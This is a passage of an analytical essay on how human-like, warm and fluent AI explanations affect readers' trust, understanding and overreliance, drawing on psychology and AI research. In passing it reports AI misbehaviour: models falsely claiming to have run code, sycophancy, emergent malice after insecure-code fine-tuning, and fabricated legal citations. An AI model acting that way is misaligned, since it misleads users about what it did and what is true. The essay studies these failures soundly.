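# Human-like style in AI explanations: whether it helps people trust and use what a model finds, and when fluency outruns accuracy

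## Background: human-like style, trust and accuracy

An AI explanation has a human-like style when its wording and presentation resemble a person talking. The text uses "I", takes turns with the reader and sounds friendly, and sometimes comes with a name or a face. Most chatbots write this way. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. People increasingly get findings from these models, meaning results or answers that range from a summary of published research to a discovery made by the model itself.

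Researchers disagree about how a human-like style affects readers. Some think it lets people without training understand and use findings they would otherwise not use. Others think it makes readers trust explanations more than the content justifies. Still others expect the effect to depend on the reader, the task and how often the model is right.

### A result that almost no reader can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line. These zeros, points where the function equals zero, encode the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every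 step of an argument. Alpöge published no paper explaining it in ordinary language. A written version exists, but it is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had first said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke.

The proof is correct. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the argument. The communities left explaining the proof's ideas to later work, which Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has started. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized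 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, that reduces the theorem to thirteen simpler-sounding hypotheses and proves none of them outright. In late November, no single text offered both certainty that the proof is correct and even a partial explanation of it.

The certificate covers only the code, so a chatbot's friendly English explanation of the proof may not match what was checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined another AI result, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid motion. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof that people were meant to read. A mathematician might catch such a mismatch, but almost everyone else has to rely on the written explanation.

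In August 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier result on the same function. An unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven lower bound on the proportion of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Parts of the announcement give readers evidence for the result. Two of the company's mathematicians validated the argument, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and a Lean version passed the standard checking tool. Other parts tell a human story. A staff member sends messages of encouragement along the lines of "believe in yourself", one mathematical step shows "courage", and "Even Claude was surprised by its own finding." These details don't affect the bound, but they may make the result easier to believe, easier to understand or more fun to read for someone who cannot follow the mathematics. An experiment has to measure these effects separately.

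### The parts of a human-like style

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to things that are not human, and many kinds of wording invite it. DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025) classified such expressions in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, drawing on earlier literature and real cases of people using language technologies. They also point out that all language is fundamentally human. An experimenter can therefore compare more human-like text with less human-like text, but cannot test text that has no human-like qualities.

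The features of human-like style can be added one at a time to a dry sentence such as "The proven lower bound on the proportion of zeta zeros on the critical line rises from 41.6% to 67.2%." In plain words, this might become "At least two thirds of the zeros are where Riemann expected them", which is easier to understand but still impersonal. The first person ("I found that at least two thirds...") adds a speaker without changing the mathematics. Conversation lets the reader ask what a zero is and get an answer before going on. Warmth is the degree to which a text leads readers to infer friendliness and good intent, and a line such as "Lovely question, and don't worry if this feels strange at first" would add it. A name or an avatar (a picture or animated face that stands for the system) can accompany any of these versions without changing the wording.

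Experiments vary different parts of human-like style, often several at once, which makes their results easy to misread. Suppose readers of a warm, first-person chat in plain words do better on a quiz than readers of a journal abstract. The plain words could account for the whole gain, and the warmth might even have lowered scores slightly. Readers who can ask questions in a conversation also get different information from those who cannot, and probably more of it. Changing only the tone, or only the pronoun, while keeping the content fixed isolates the effect of style much better, but it is less like the way people actually use chatbots.

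Fluency is how smoothly a text reads and how easily a reader takes it in, whether or not it is true. It is separate from warmth and personality, since an encyclopedia entry can be very fluent with no personality and a kind message from a friend can be muddled. Psychologists have linked ease of reading to belief, so a study of warmth needs to keep the versions it compares equally readable.

### Why models sound human by default

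Claude's human-like style is partly deliberate. In *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of research from February 2026, Anthropic says it trains Claude to chat conversationally and to respond warmly and empathetically. But it says this training is far from the full explanation, because human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and it would not know how to train an assistant without it.

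Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the full account in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit earlier writers with the basic idea. Their account follows the two stages of a model's training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents continue, and many of those documents involve people. In one of their examples, Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. After training on enough such text, it can simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots.

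Next, in post-training, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage selects and refines one of the model's many characters, which remains a character afterward. In their view, a person using a chatbot is talking to that character, and the model is something like the character's author.

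Some of the evidence is anecdotal. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, promised a customer it would deliver in person and described the blazer it said it was wearing. Developers seem unlikely to have rewarded this behavior, which could have come from human text.

More telling evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, even on topics unrelated to code. In Marks and colleagues' explanation, a character who would slip security holes into someone's program is perhaps malicious, so the training strengthens malice in general. If this is right, the broad change should not appear when the training prompts openly request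 insecure code, because writing it then no longer implies malice. It does not appear, even though the code is the same.

Studies of models' internal activity also support this. Lu and colleagues, whose work the post describes, found a direction in that activity that tracks how Assistant-like the model's current character is. The direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Chen and colleagues found similar directions for single traits, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth.

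Models make mistakes that no ordinary person would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the author rather than the character, just as a novelist who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C will have even a competent character say so. This explanation is plausible, but it could account for nearly any odd behaviour, so such behaviour hardly tests the theory. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers, and Anthropic adds that it may fit less well as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

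Even if the theory is only partly right, a model's human manner comes from the text it learned from, while its accuracy depends on what it can actually do, so a model can sound human and still be wrong. In one example from the post, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out that the sum was correct, answered that it was not, then reversed itself and apologised for the confusion, all in courteous English. In another, OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, which did not exist. Human researchers naturally write sentences like "I ran it and it works", and a model can produce them without having run anything.

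If a model learns a whole character from its examples, as the theory proposes, then training it on warm examples may also teach it other habits found in warm people's writing, including a reluctance to contradict anyone. This is only an inference so far, and it needs to be tested in separate experiments.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust is a person's confidence in a source, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or rejects an answer. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Underreliance gets less attention, though a patient who dismisses correct advice can be harmed just as much as one who follows wrong advice. Whether a style that raises trust helps readers depends on which answers they then accept.

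People's attitudes are also hard to infer from their behaviour. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Among those answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts or another outside authority, and 1.33% gave a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time.

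In the other 71.3% they carried on. Some of them presumably trusted the answer. Others may not have cared, or may have looked it up in another window, which the records would not show. The 28.7% is approximate because a language model sorted the replies. The one human auditor reviewed only samples of those the model had labelled as checks or challenges, so the number it missed is unknown.

Many experiments instead ask people to estimate the probability that an answer is right. Two properties of these estimates matter. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and three people read all the answers.

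| Reader | Confidence in the 60 right answers | Confidence in the 40 wrong answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Carla | 90% | 15% | 60% |

Ana is overconfident by 20 points. Ben's average confidence matches the model's accuracy, but it doesn't help him decide which answers to check. Carla has the same average confidence as Ben but can tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this ability, called discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana and Ben both score 0.5, which is chance level, and Carla scores 1.

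If friendlier wording adds ten points to everyone's confidence in every answer, all three readers become overconfident, or more overconfident than they were, and none gets better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same ten points would have made Ana's average confidence equal to the model's accuracy. We can't tell these situations apart if an experiment's results show only that confidence rose.

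The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers are a kind of confidence. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the confidence those probabilities warrant. If a model gives its answer a probability of 60% and readers are 80% sure of it, the gap is 20 percentage points, and the wording has failed to convey the uncertainty in the model's probabilities.

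### How people judge a machine that talks

In the 1990s, long before chatbots became fluent, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know they are not dealing with a person. In one experiment from this line of work, people were polite to a computer they had just used, rating it more generously when the request for a rating appeared on that computer than when it appeared on a different one. If this habit carries over to chatbots, people may give a conversational answer some of the courtesy they give a human speaker, including a reluctance to ask for proof.

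By contrast, S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Pennsylvania State University, proposed that people use a machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which whatever comes from a machine seems objective, precise and free of personal motives. If so, a chatty style could make people trust a model less than they would if it sounded less like a person.

Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick argue that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth is whether someone means well, and competence is whether they can do what they intend. Getting a finding right is a matter of competence, and a kind tone is not evidence of it. But readers may still judge competence by tone, and they can err in either direction. A remark like "I was surprised by this one too" might make a model seem like an honest colleague to one reader and an amateur to another.

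## The case that a human-like style helps people use an AI's findings

Supporters of a human-like style argue that a correct result does little good until people understand it, apply it or build on it. People without training find this easier when an explanation uses familiar words and they can ask about anything they didn't follow. A chatbot that talks like a person offers both on almost any subject. Distrust also does harm, because people who are put off by an explanation may ignore a correct result and lose its benefits.

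Mathematicians, computer scientists and chatbot designers have each argued for some of these claims, with evidence of very uneven quality.

### Results without understanding

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Normally, they write, mathematicians discuss a new result in talks, simplify it and connect it to earlier ideas until a textbook can present it to students. Over decades or centuries, some ideas become tools that the whole population uses. They complain that AI companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released two months later, fits this complaint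 well.

In August, Terence Tao said that good stories help get a result read, as does describing what worked and what didn't, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He also called current AI tools "very opaque about their process". He comes close to asking for a more human style of reporting, but the story has to be true, and models sometimes describe work they never did.

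The declaration supports chatbots less than it may seem to. Tao and the other medallists want ideas to pass from person to person, and they say that ideas conceived by AI need willing mathematicians to develop them. A chatbot that explained theorems privately to each reader might weaken that exchange between people.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and people need no expertise to get their exact location from GPS. People can indeed use many findings without understanding them, but an explanation matters more when they have to decide something for themselves, such as whether a medical result applies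 to them.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, also puts understanding first. But he notes that universities and journals have long rewarded researchers for producing papers, and he questions the assumption that AI will become good only at proving theorems. If models become equally good at explaining them, they could do some of the work that the medallists fear nobody will do.

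### Familiar words and the chance to ask

Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that timing, tone, persona and the history of a conversation are part of an explanation and affect how well it works. In one of their scenarios, adapted from studies of older adults, a health app correctly warns Margaret, who is 72, that it has found something she should discuss with her doctor. When she asks what prompted the warning, the app replies with clinical measurements, including "Medication adherence score: 61% (below recommended baseline)". She reads the reply twice, puts down her phone and doesn't mention the matter at her next appointment, so she gets no benefit from the warning.

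Mathur and Desai suggest that the app spread the explanation over several turns, invite questions and match its wording to what Margaret has understood before. These are sensible suggestions, but the scenario is an illustration and can't show which of them would help. Much of the problem might disappear if the app wrote, "You have often been tired this week, your blood pressure is high and you have missed some of your tablets," a sentence that could also appear in a printed leaflet. Mathur and Desai leave open whether a warm agent and an authoritative one would be understood equally well if they gave the same content. They also concede that a fluent explanation that fits the conversation may encourage too much trust.

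There is better evidence that people reject correct answers. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. When the AI was already better than the person, human involvement often reduced performance.

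That last result shows that underreliance can reduce accuracy when a person can either accept an AI's answer or replace it. Accepting a wrong answer leaves the pair exactly as wrong as the AI alone. The pair can do worse than the AI only if the person replaces right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. But the average doesn't show why people rejected the answers. King lists a failure to understand them as one possible reason, along with unnecessary interference in tasks that the AI already does better.

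### Michie's test of an explanation

In 1988 the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the data. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that most modern machine learning is weak by this standard, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go.

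The ultra-strong grade is useful here because it measures what people can do after an explanation, whether or not they liked it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express the benefit as a difference between two groups:

benefit = average score after studying the machine's explanation − average score after studying only the examples

If the benefit is negative, the explanation has done harm.

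The first experiment to show an ultra-strong learner came thirty years after Michie's proposal. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The students saw facts about an invented branch of chemistry and examples that were or were not "exothermic". Under the hidden rule, X was exothermic with Y if a chain of two links led from X to Y, just as two parent links connect a grandparent to a grandchild. A program called Metagol had learned this rule from the examples.

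Twenty-two students first tried to find the rule themselves and answered seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven equivalent questions. Only one found the correct rule unaided, and the researchers left that student out of the comparison. The others averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw the rules and 5.24 afterward. Practice could explain some of the gain but probably not most of it, because a separate group of 21 who saw the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33.

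The experiment shows that the students could apply the rule they were given to new cases. It isn't surprising that people do better when they are given the rule, but a person who receives a finding from an AI is in much the same position. The students needed little human-like style to use the rules. Metagol's rules were bare Prolog code, similar to "p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)", without a speaker, conversation or warmth, and the students could use them because they had learned to read the code.

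In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students short programs about family relations. The students understood them better when the programs used familiar names like "father" and "mother" than when they used meaningless labels like "q1".

An explanation can also make people worse at a task. Lun Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, studied people learning simple two-player games. Explanations within a "cognitive window", roughly the limit of what a learner can absorb and use, improved their play, but explanations outside it left them playing significantly worse than people who had learned unaided.

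Most people would not understand Metagol's code, so in 2025 Ai and colleagues tested whether it would help to have a language model translate such rules into ordinary English. Participants learned how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults evenly. With eight possible faults, a four-four split gives one bit of information, while a one-seven split gives only about 0.54. Participants then chose first tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and a search through an ordered list, and the researchers scored each choice by the information it would give.

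Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 also read short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three problems. Yet AI judges had rated the models' explanations above the handwritten templates that had worked in earlier studies. Some highly rated candidate explanations contained a critical error, which human experts caught before the trial.

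Among the 56 people who did well on their first trial, those given the short expert explanations did better on circuits than both other groups. The analysis was exploratory and the subgroup was small, so this result is only a hint. The researchers suspect that the models' explanations, which were longer and more neatly structured, took too much effort to read for a fairly simple task.

The trial used models from early 2025, and newer ones may explain better. Participants also couldn't ask questions, the feature that supporters of conversation value most. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) notes that Michie's own scheme also covers only communication from the machine to the person. So the trial counts against the idea that clear-looking prose is enough, but it doesn't test conversation.

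King wants AI systems that do science to meet the ultra-strong standard. He writes that their explanations should improve scientists' performance, "not merely sound fluent". He would test whether scientists taught by an AI can make predictions, design experiments or solve problems that they couldn't before. He also expects a mathematician and a biologist to need different explanations, which favours a system that adapts to its reader.

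King adds that an explanation must be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind the result, because a fluent account may be a rationalisation produced afterward. Michie's test doesn't check for faithfulness, so a made-up story about how a model reached its result could pass by helping scientists make good predictions.

### Human-like manner as a design choice

Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) give the most direct defence of human-like style itself in *Humanizing Machines*. They argue that research on human-like AI focuses too much on excessive trust and deception and gives designers little guidance. They see human-like cues as something designers can adjust to suit users' goals. The cues may be perceptual (an avatar), linguistic ("I" or "please"), behavioural (taking turns or adapting to the user) or cognitive (showing reasoning or admitting doubt).

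They argue that familiar terms make a system easier to use, and they cite work on making legal reasoning tools accessible to non-experts. In another example, a medical AI explains a recommendation through ethical principles that doctors already use, such as respect for a patient's autonomy. The doctors can then follow its reasoning and object to it. This is probably their best case for reporting findings in a human-like style, because readers can check reasoning presented in a familiar form.

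Xiao and colleagues say the cues have to match what the system can do, what people are using it for and the culture those people come from. For instance, the word "maybe" can seem polite to Americans and evasive to Koreans. The researchers say they ran no user studies.

Much of the research that Xiao and colleagues cite in favour of human-like cues measures trust, credibility or engagement. They report, for example, that first-person pronouns and emotive language make a model's output seem more credible and less risky. That helps readers only if the output deserves to be trusted, and separate experiments on tone and trust are needed to determine how often it does. For search engines, Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping cognitive cues to a minimum because the cues may mislead people about how far to trust the results. Asking a chatbot for a research finding is close to searching, so their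 advice favours restraint here too.

The evidence for intelligible explanations is therefore much better than the evidence for a human-like manner, and an explanation can be intelligible without sounding human. Mathur and Desai give an example of a plain explanation: "Your past hospital visits were the strongest factor in this prediction." Almost anyone can understand it, though it has no "I" and no warmth. A program could also answer follow-up questions without a personality, in the style of an encyclopedia.

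Warmth could still help indirectly. Mathur and Desai note that older adults often underreport their concerns when they feel overwhelmed or fear being dismissed. A kind reply might encourage Margaret to ask a second question and learn something she would otherwise have missed. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same facts in different tones, then comparing how many questions they ask and how much they understand. If the warmer group reported more confidence but didn't ask or understand more, the argument for warmth would fail.

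### Discoveries that people cannot follow

This case assumes that someone can explain the finding. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, want AI to produce physical theories that people can understand. They raise the objection, however, that some discoveries may rest on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems can communicate to one another but cannot explain to people. Insisting on human understanding might then only slow progress. They see early signs of this in cooperating AI agents that drift away from ordinary language and in models that reason in internal numerical states instead of words.

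They reply that physics would still need explicit theories that experiments can prove wrong. It is harder to supervise and verify a system that predicts without explaining, and harder to find out where it fails. They also think people need explanations to steer AI toward kinds of discovery it cannot yet make.

This reply gives good reasons to want explanations, but it doesn't show that every discovery has one that people can follow. It is also weaker in mathematics than in physics, because Lean could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had explained its ideas, while no program can certify a theory of gravity in the same way. According to *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022), Michie himself thought opaque models might be useful because their unexpected predictions could force scientists to develop new explanations.

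If some discoveries are beyond human understanding, a chatbot could still describe them in friendly English. Readers would get an analogy at best, and they couldn't use it to check the result or work out what follows from it.

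## The case that fluent and warm language misleads

Critics of a human-like style also start from readers who can't check a finding. These readers, they argue, have to judge an explanation partly by how it sounds, and a language model can make almost anything sound good. The argument has four steps:

1. People take ease of reading, confidence and friendliness as signs that a speaker knows the subject and means well.
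2. Among people, these signs carry some information, because they are costly to fake or tend to come with competence.
3. A language model produces them equally well when it is wrong.
4. They therefore raise belief in the model's answers without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

Common sense suggests that the way people talk is some evidence of whether to trust them. Someone who can talk smoothly about tax law for ten minutes has usually spent years on it. A doctor who sounds certain and turns out to be wrong may lose patients, so a careful doctor sounds certain only with good reason. Friendliness is a weaker sign, since swindlers are friendly too, but it takes effort to keep up for years. A model can sound fluent, certain and friendly without the years of study, the risk of losing patients or the sustained effort.

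Suppose a colleague answers half of all questions correctly and sounds fluent in 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 are fluent and right and 20 are fluent and wrong, so a fluent answer is right two times in three, while a halting one is right only one time in four. Now suppose a model is also right half the time but fluent in every answer. A reader who trusts those answers as much as the colleague's fluent ones will overestimate their accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

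Much of the evidence for the first step comes from psychology experiments that had nothing to do with AI.

### Ease of reading and belief

Fluency, which psychologists call processing fluency, has many sources. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists legible handwriting, readable fonts, clear sound and a familiar accent among them.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether being easy to read is enough to make a claim seem truer. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half naming well-known cities and half naming obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, either in blue or red, which were easy to read, or in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would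 predict, and the easier ones more often than that.

The colour of a sentence is unrelated to the geographical claim it makes, so the design cleanly separates ease of reading from content. But the effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. When they combined their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

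Repetition also makes statements easier to process, and its effect on belief is larger and has held up better. An earlier meta-analysis put the effect at 0.49 standard deviations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) draws on 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Spreading an explanation over a conversation, as Mathur and Desai suggest, might make a finding more believable as well as easier to follow, whether or not it is true, if the chatbot restates it over several friendly turns.

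*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* summarises the usual explanation, which is that people have learned from experience that fluent information tends to be true. People do find statements they know to be true easier to read than those they know to be false. If this explanation is right, relying on fluency is reasonable, but it misleads people when something other than truth makes a text easy to read.

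None of these numbers carries over directly to AI explanations. Changing a colour doesn't change the content, but rewriting a paragraph to read smoothly often makes it clearer too, so some of the extra belief might come from better understanding.

### The feeling of understanding

People can also be wrong about how well they understand something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one such error the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. For four items, they wrote out the mechanism step by step, answered a question that required understanding it, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding again.

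People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later researchers found the same overconfidence in children and experts.

Part of the cause may be that "How does this work?" can mean either "How do I use this?" or "What mechanism makes this work?" In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker asks the question because they want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. People who know how to use a device may therefore feel that they know how it works.

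Readers of an AI's findings could make a similar mistake. Someone who reads that at least two thirds of the zeta zeros are where Riemann expected them knows the result, and may feel that they also know why it is true. But Rozenblit and Keil didn't compare fluent explanations with clumsy ones, so their experiment can't show that style makes the illusion worse. It does show that trying to explain something can expose a gap that the person hadn't noticed. Someone talking to a chatbot can easily avoid trying, because the chatbot will always explain again. The chatbot could also test the reader's understanding by asking them to explain the finding back.

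### Neuroscience that explains nothing

Deena Weisberg and colleagues came closer to testing style in 2008. They asked people to rate explanations of psychological phenomena, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one only restated the result, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Half the explanations also included a remark about brain scans and the frontal lobe that explained nothing further.

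The remark made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students taking a neuroscience course. A group of 48 experts didn't find bad explanations more satisfying with the remark, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it.

Later work mostly supports the effect for text but not for pictures. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people to test whether a brain image makes the accompanying article more credible. Across these experiments and the original study, ratings of articles with and without a brain image differed by about 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

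*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports two further tests. In the classroom, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, so the neuroscience seems to have lowered its rating. In a preregistered online study, 430 people with varying expertise rated explanations of 18 phenomena. The neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. The online participants were also surprisingly bad at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, the good ones averaged 0.89 and the bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing.

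Across 60 experiments with non-experts, irrelevant neuroscience had a small average effect of about 0.25 standard deviations. The true effect may be smaller, because some null results probably went unpublished. The effect also depends on what researchers ask. In studies that compared separate groups of readers, neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and perceived understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but raised agreement with the claim by only 0.09. In one experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, it greatly increased how well people thought they understood a study but didn't affect whether they found it convincing or noticed its flaw.

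This fits poorly with the fourth step of the argument, that the signs raise belief. Irrelevant neuroscience mostly gives people an unearned feeling of understanding. That can still be harmful if people who feel they understand stop asking questions, but these experiments didn't measure whether they do.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) that people were more satisfied by longer explanations, independently of any neuroscience in them. Chatbots tend to write long answers, so researchers who compare a chatty explanation with a terse one need to account for length.

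### What changes when a language model writes the explanation

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, and warned that it showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding and so seem credible. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* applies his warning to current chatbots in education. Human-like qualities may help students remember material, but they may also make the chatbot's errors harder to notice.

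Current language models are much more sophisticated than ELIZA. In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) review research suggesting that these models often write more persuasively and empathetically than people, and that they are good at inferring a user's traits from text. They write that the models do this without any true empathy or social understanding. In a shorter article for general readers, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (2025), they suggest that a machine that seems to know exactly what a person needs to hear may already exist.

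As its title implies, the paper covers benefits as well as dangers, and both can come from the same skills. A model that can work out what a reader already knows can tailor an explanation of a theorem to that reader, but it can tailor a false claim just as well, which supports the third step.

Training may strengthen the misleading signs. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people who rate models' answers often prefer confident-sounding ones, whether or not they are correct. Developers use such ratings to train models, so training can reward sounding sure. Readers also tend to take a statement without "perhaps" or "I think" as confident, so a model can seem certain without saying that it is.

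Their review traces overreliance to three sets of causes. The first is the model's human-like language, sycophancy and expressions of certainty. The second is the surrounding system's interface, its explanations and whether anything slows the user down, such as an extra click before accepting an answer. The third is the user's limited time and attention, past experience and biases. Even people who don't especially trust a model may accept its answer because checking takes too long.

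The review also distinguishes sounding friendly from sounding expert. Citations, tidy structure and an assertive tone can make an answer seem authoritative even if it isn't warm. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a chatbot had made up. The lawyers were probably misled because the citations looked like ordinary legal citations, not because the chatbot was friendly. Removing "I" and the pleasantries from a model's answers would not fix this problem.

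How often overreliance happens is much less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge a general lack of evidence and say that the known harms are often isolated cases. They used three language models to sort 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents and found that reports involving overreliance had increased as AI spread. But the reports cover AI systems of all kinds, including ones that don't talk, and don't measure how many people used AI without trouble. They can't show that a human-like style caused any of the incidents.

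Ibrahim and colleagues blame the lack of evidence partly on poor measures. If a reader and a model give the same answer, the reader may have relied on the model or may have thought so all along. Some experimenters therefore ask for the reader's answer both before and after the advice. When the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (model's answer − first answer)

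A reader who first guesses 100, sees the model's answer of 200 and settles on 150 has given that answer a weight of 0.5. This measure works for a single estimate but not for a long conversation, where the model may influence the reader's questions as well as their conclusions. A high weight alone doesn't show overreliance, because the model's answer may be right.

### If the model is usually right

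The main reply to the critics is that fluency can be a valid sign of accuracy if fluent answers are usually right. If the model is right 95% of the time, a reader who gives every fluent answer about a 67% chance of being right is underconfident by about 28 percentage points, and a more persuasive style would bring the reader's confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

Fluency may also help people choose between sources. If a good model's well-written answers are more accurate than badly written forum posts, a reader who prefers the well-written source will do better on average. The third step compares one model's right answers with its wrong ones, and fluency may not help readers tell those apart even if it helps them choose a source.

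A model's average accuracy may hide large differences between subjects. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a general-purpose model can seem competent at everything, and that people struggle to use its successes in one field to predict its failures in another. A model might answer questions about common and rare drugs in the same assured tone, but be right 99% of the time about the common ones and 60% of the time about the rare ones. Readers who learned to trust it on common drugs would trust it too much on rare ones.

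They also argue that errors become harder to spot as models improve, because the wrong answers become more convincing. Whether readers end up better off depends on both changes:

wrong answers accepted = number of errors × share of errors the reader misses

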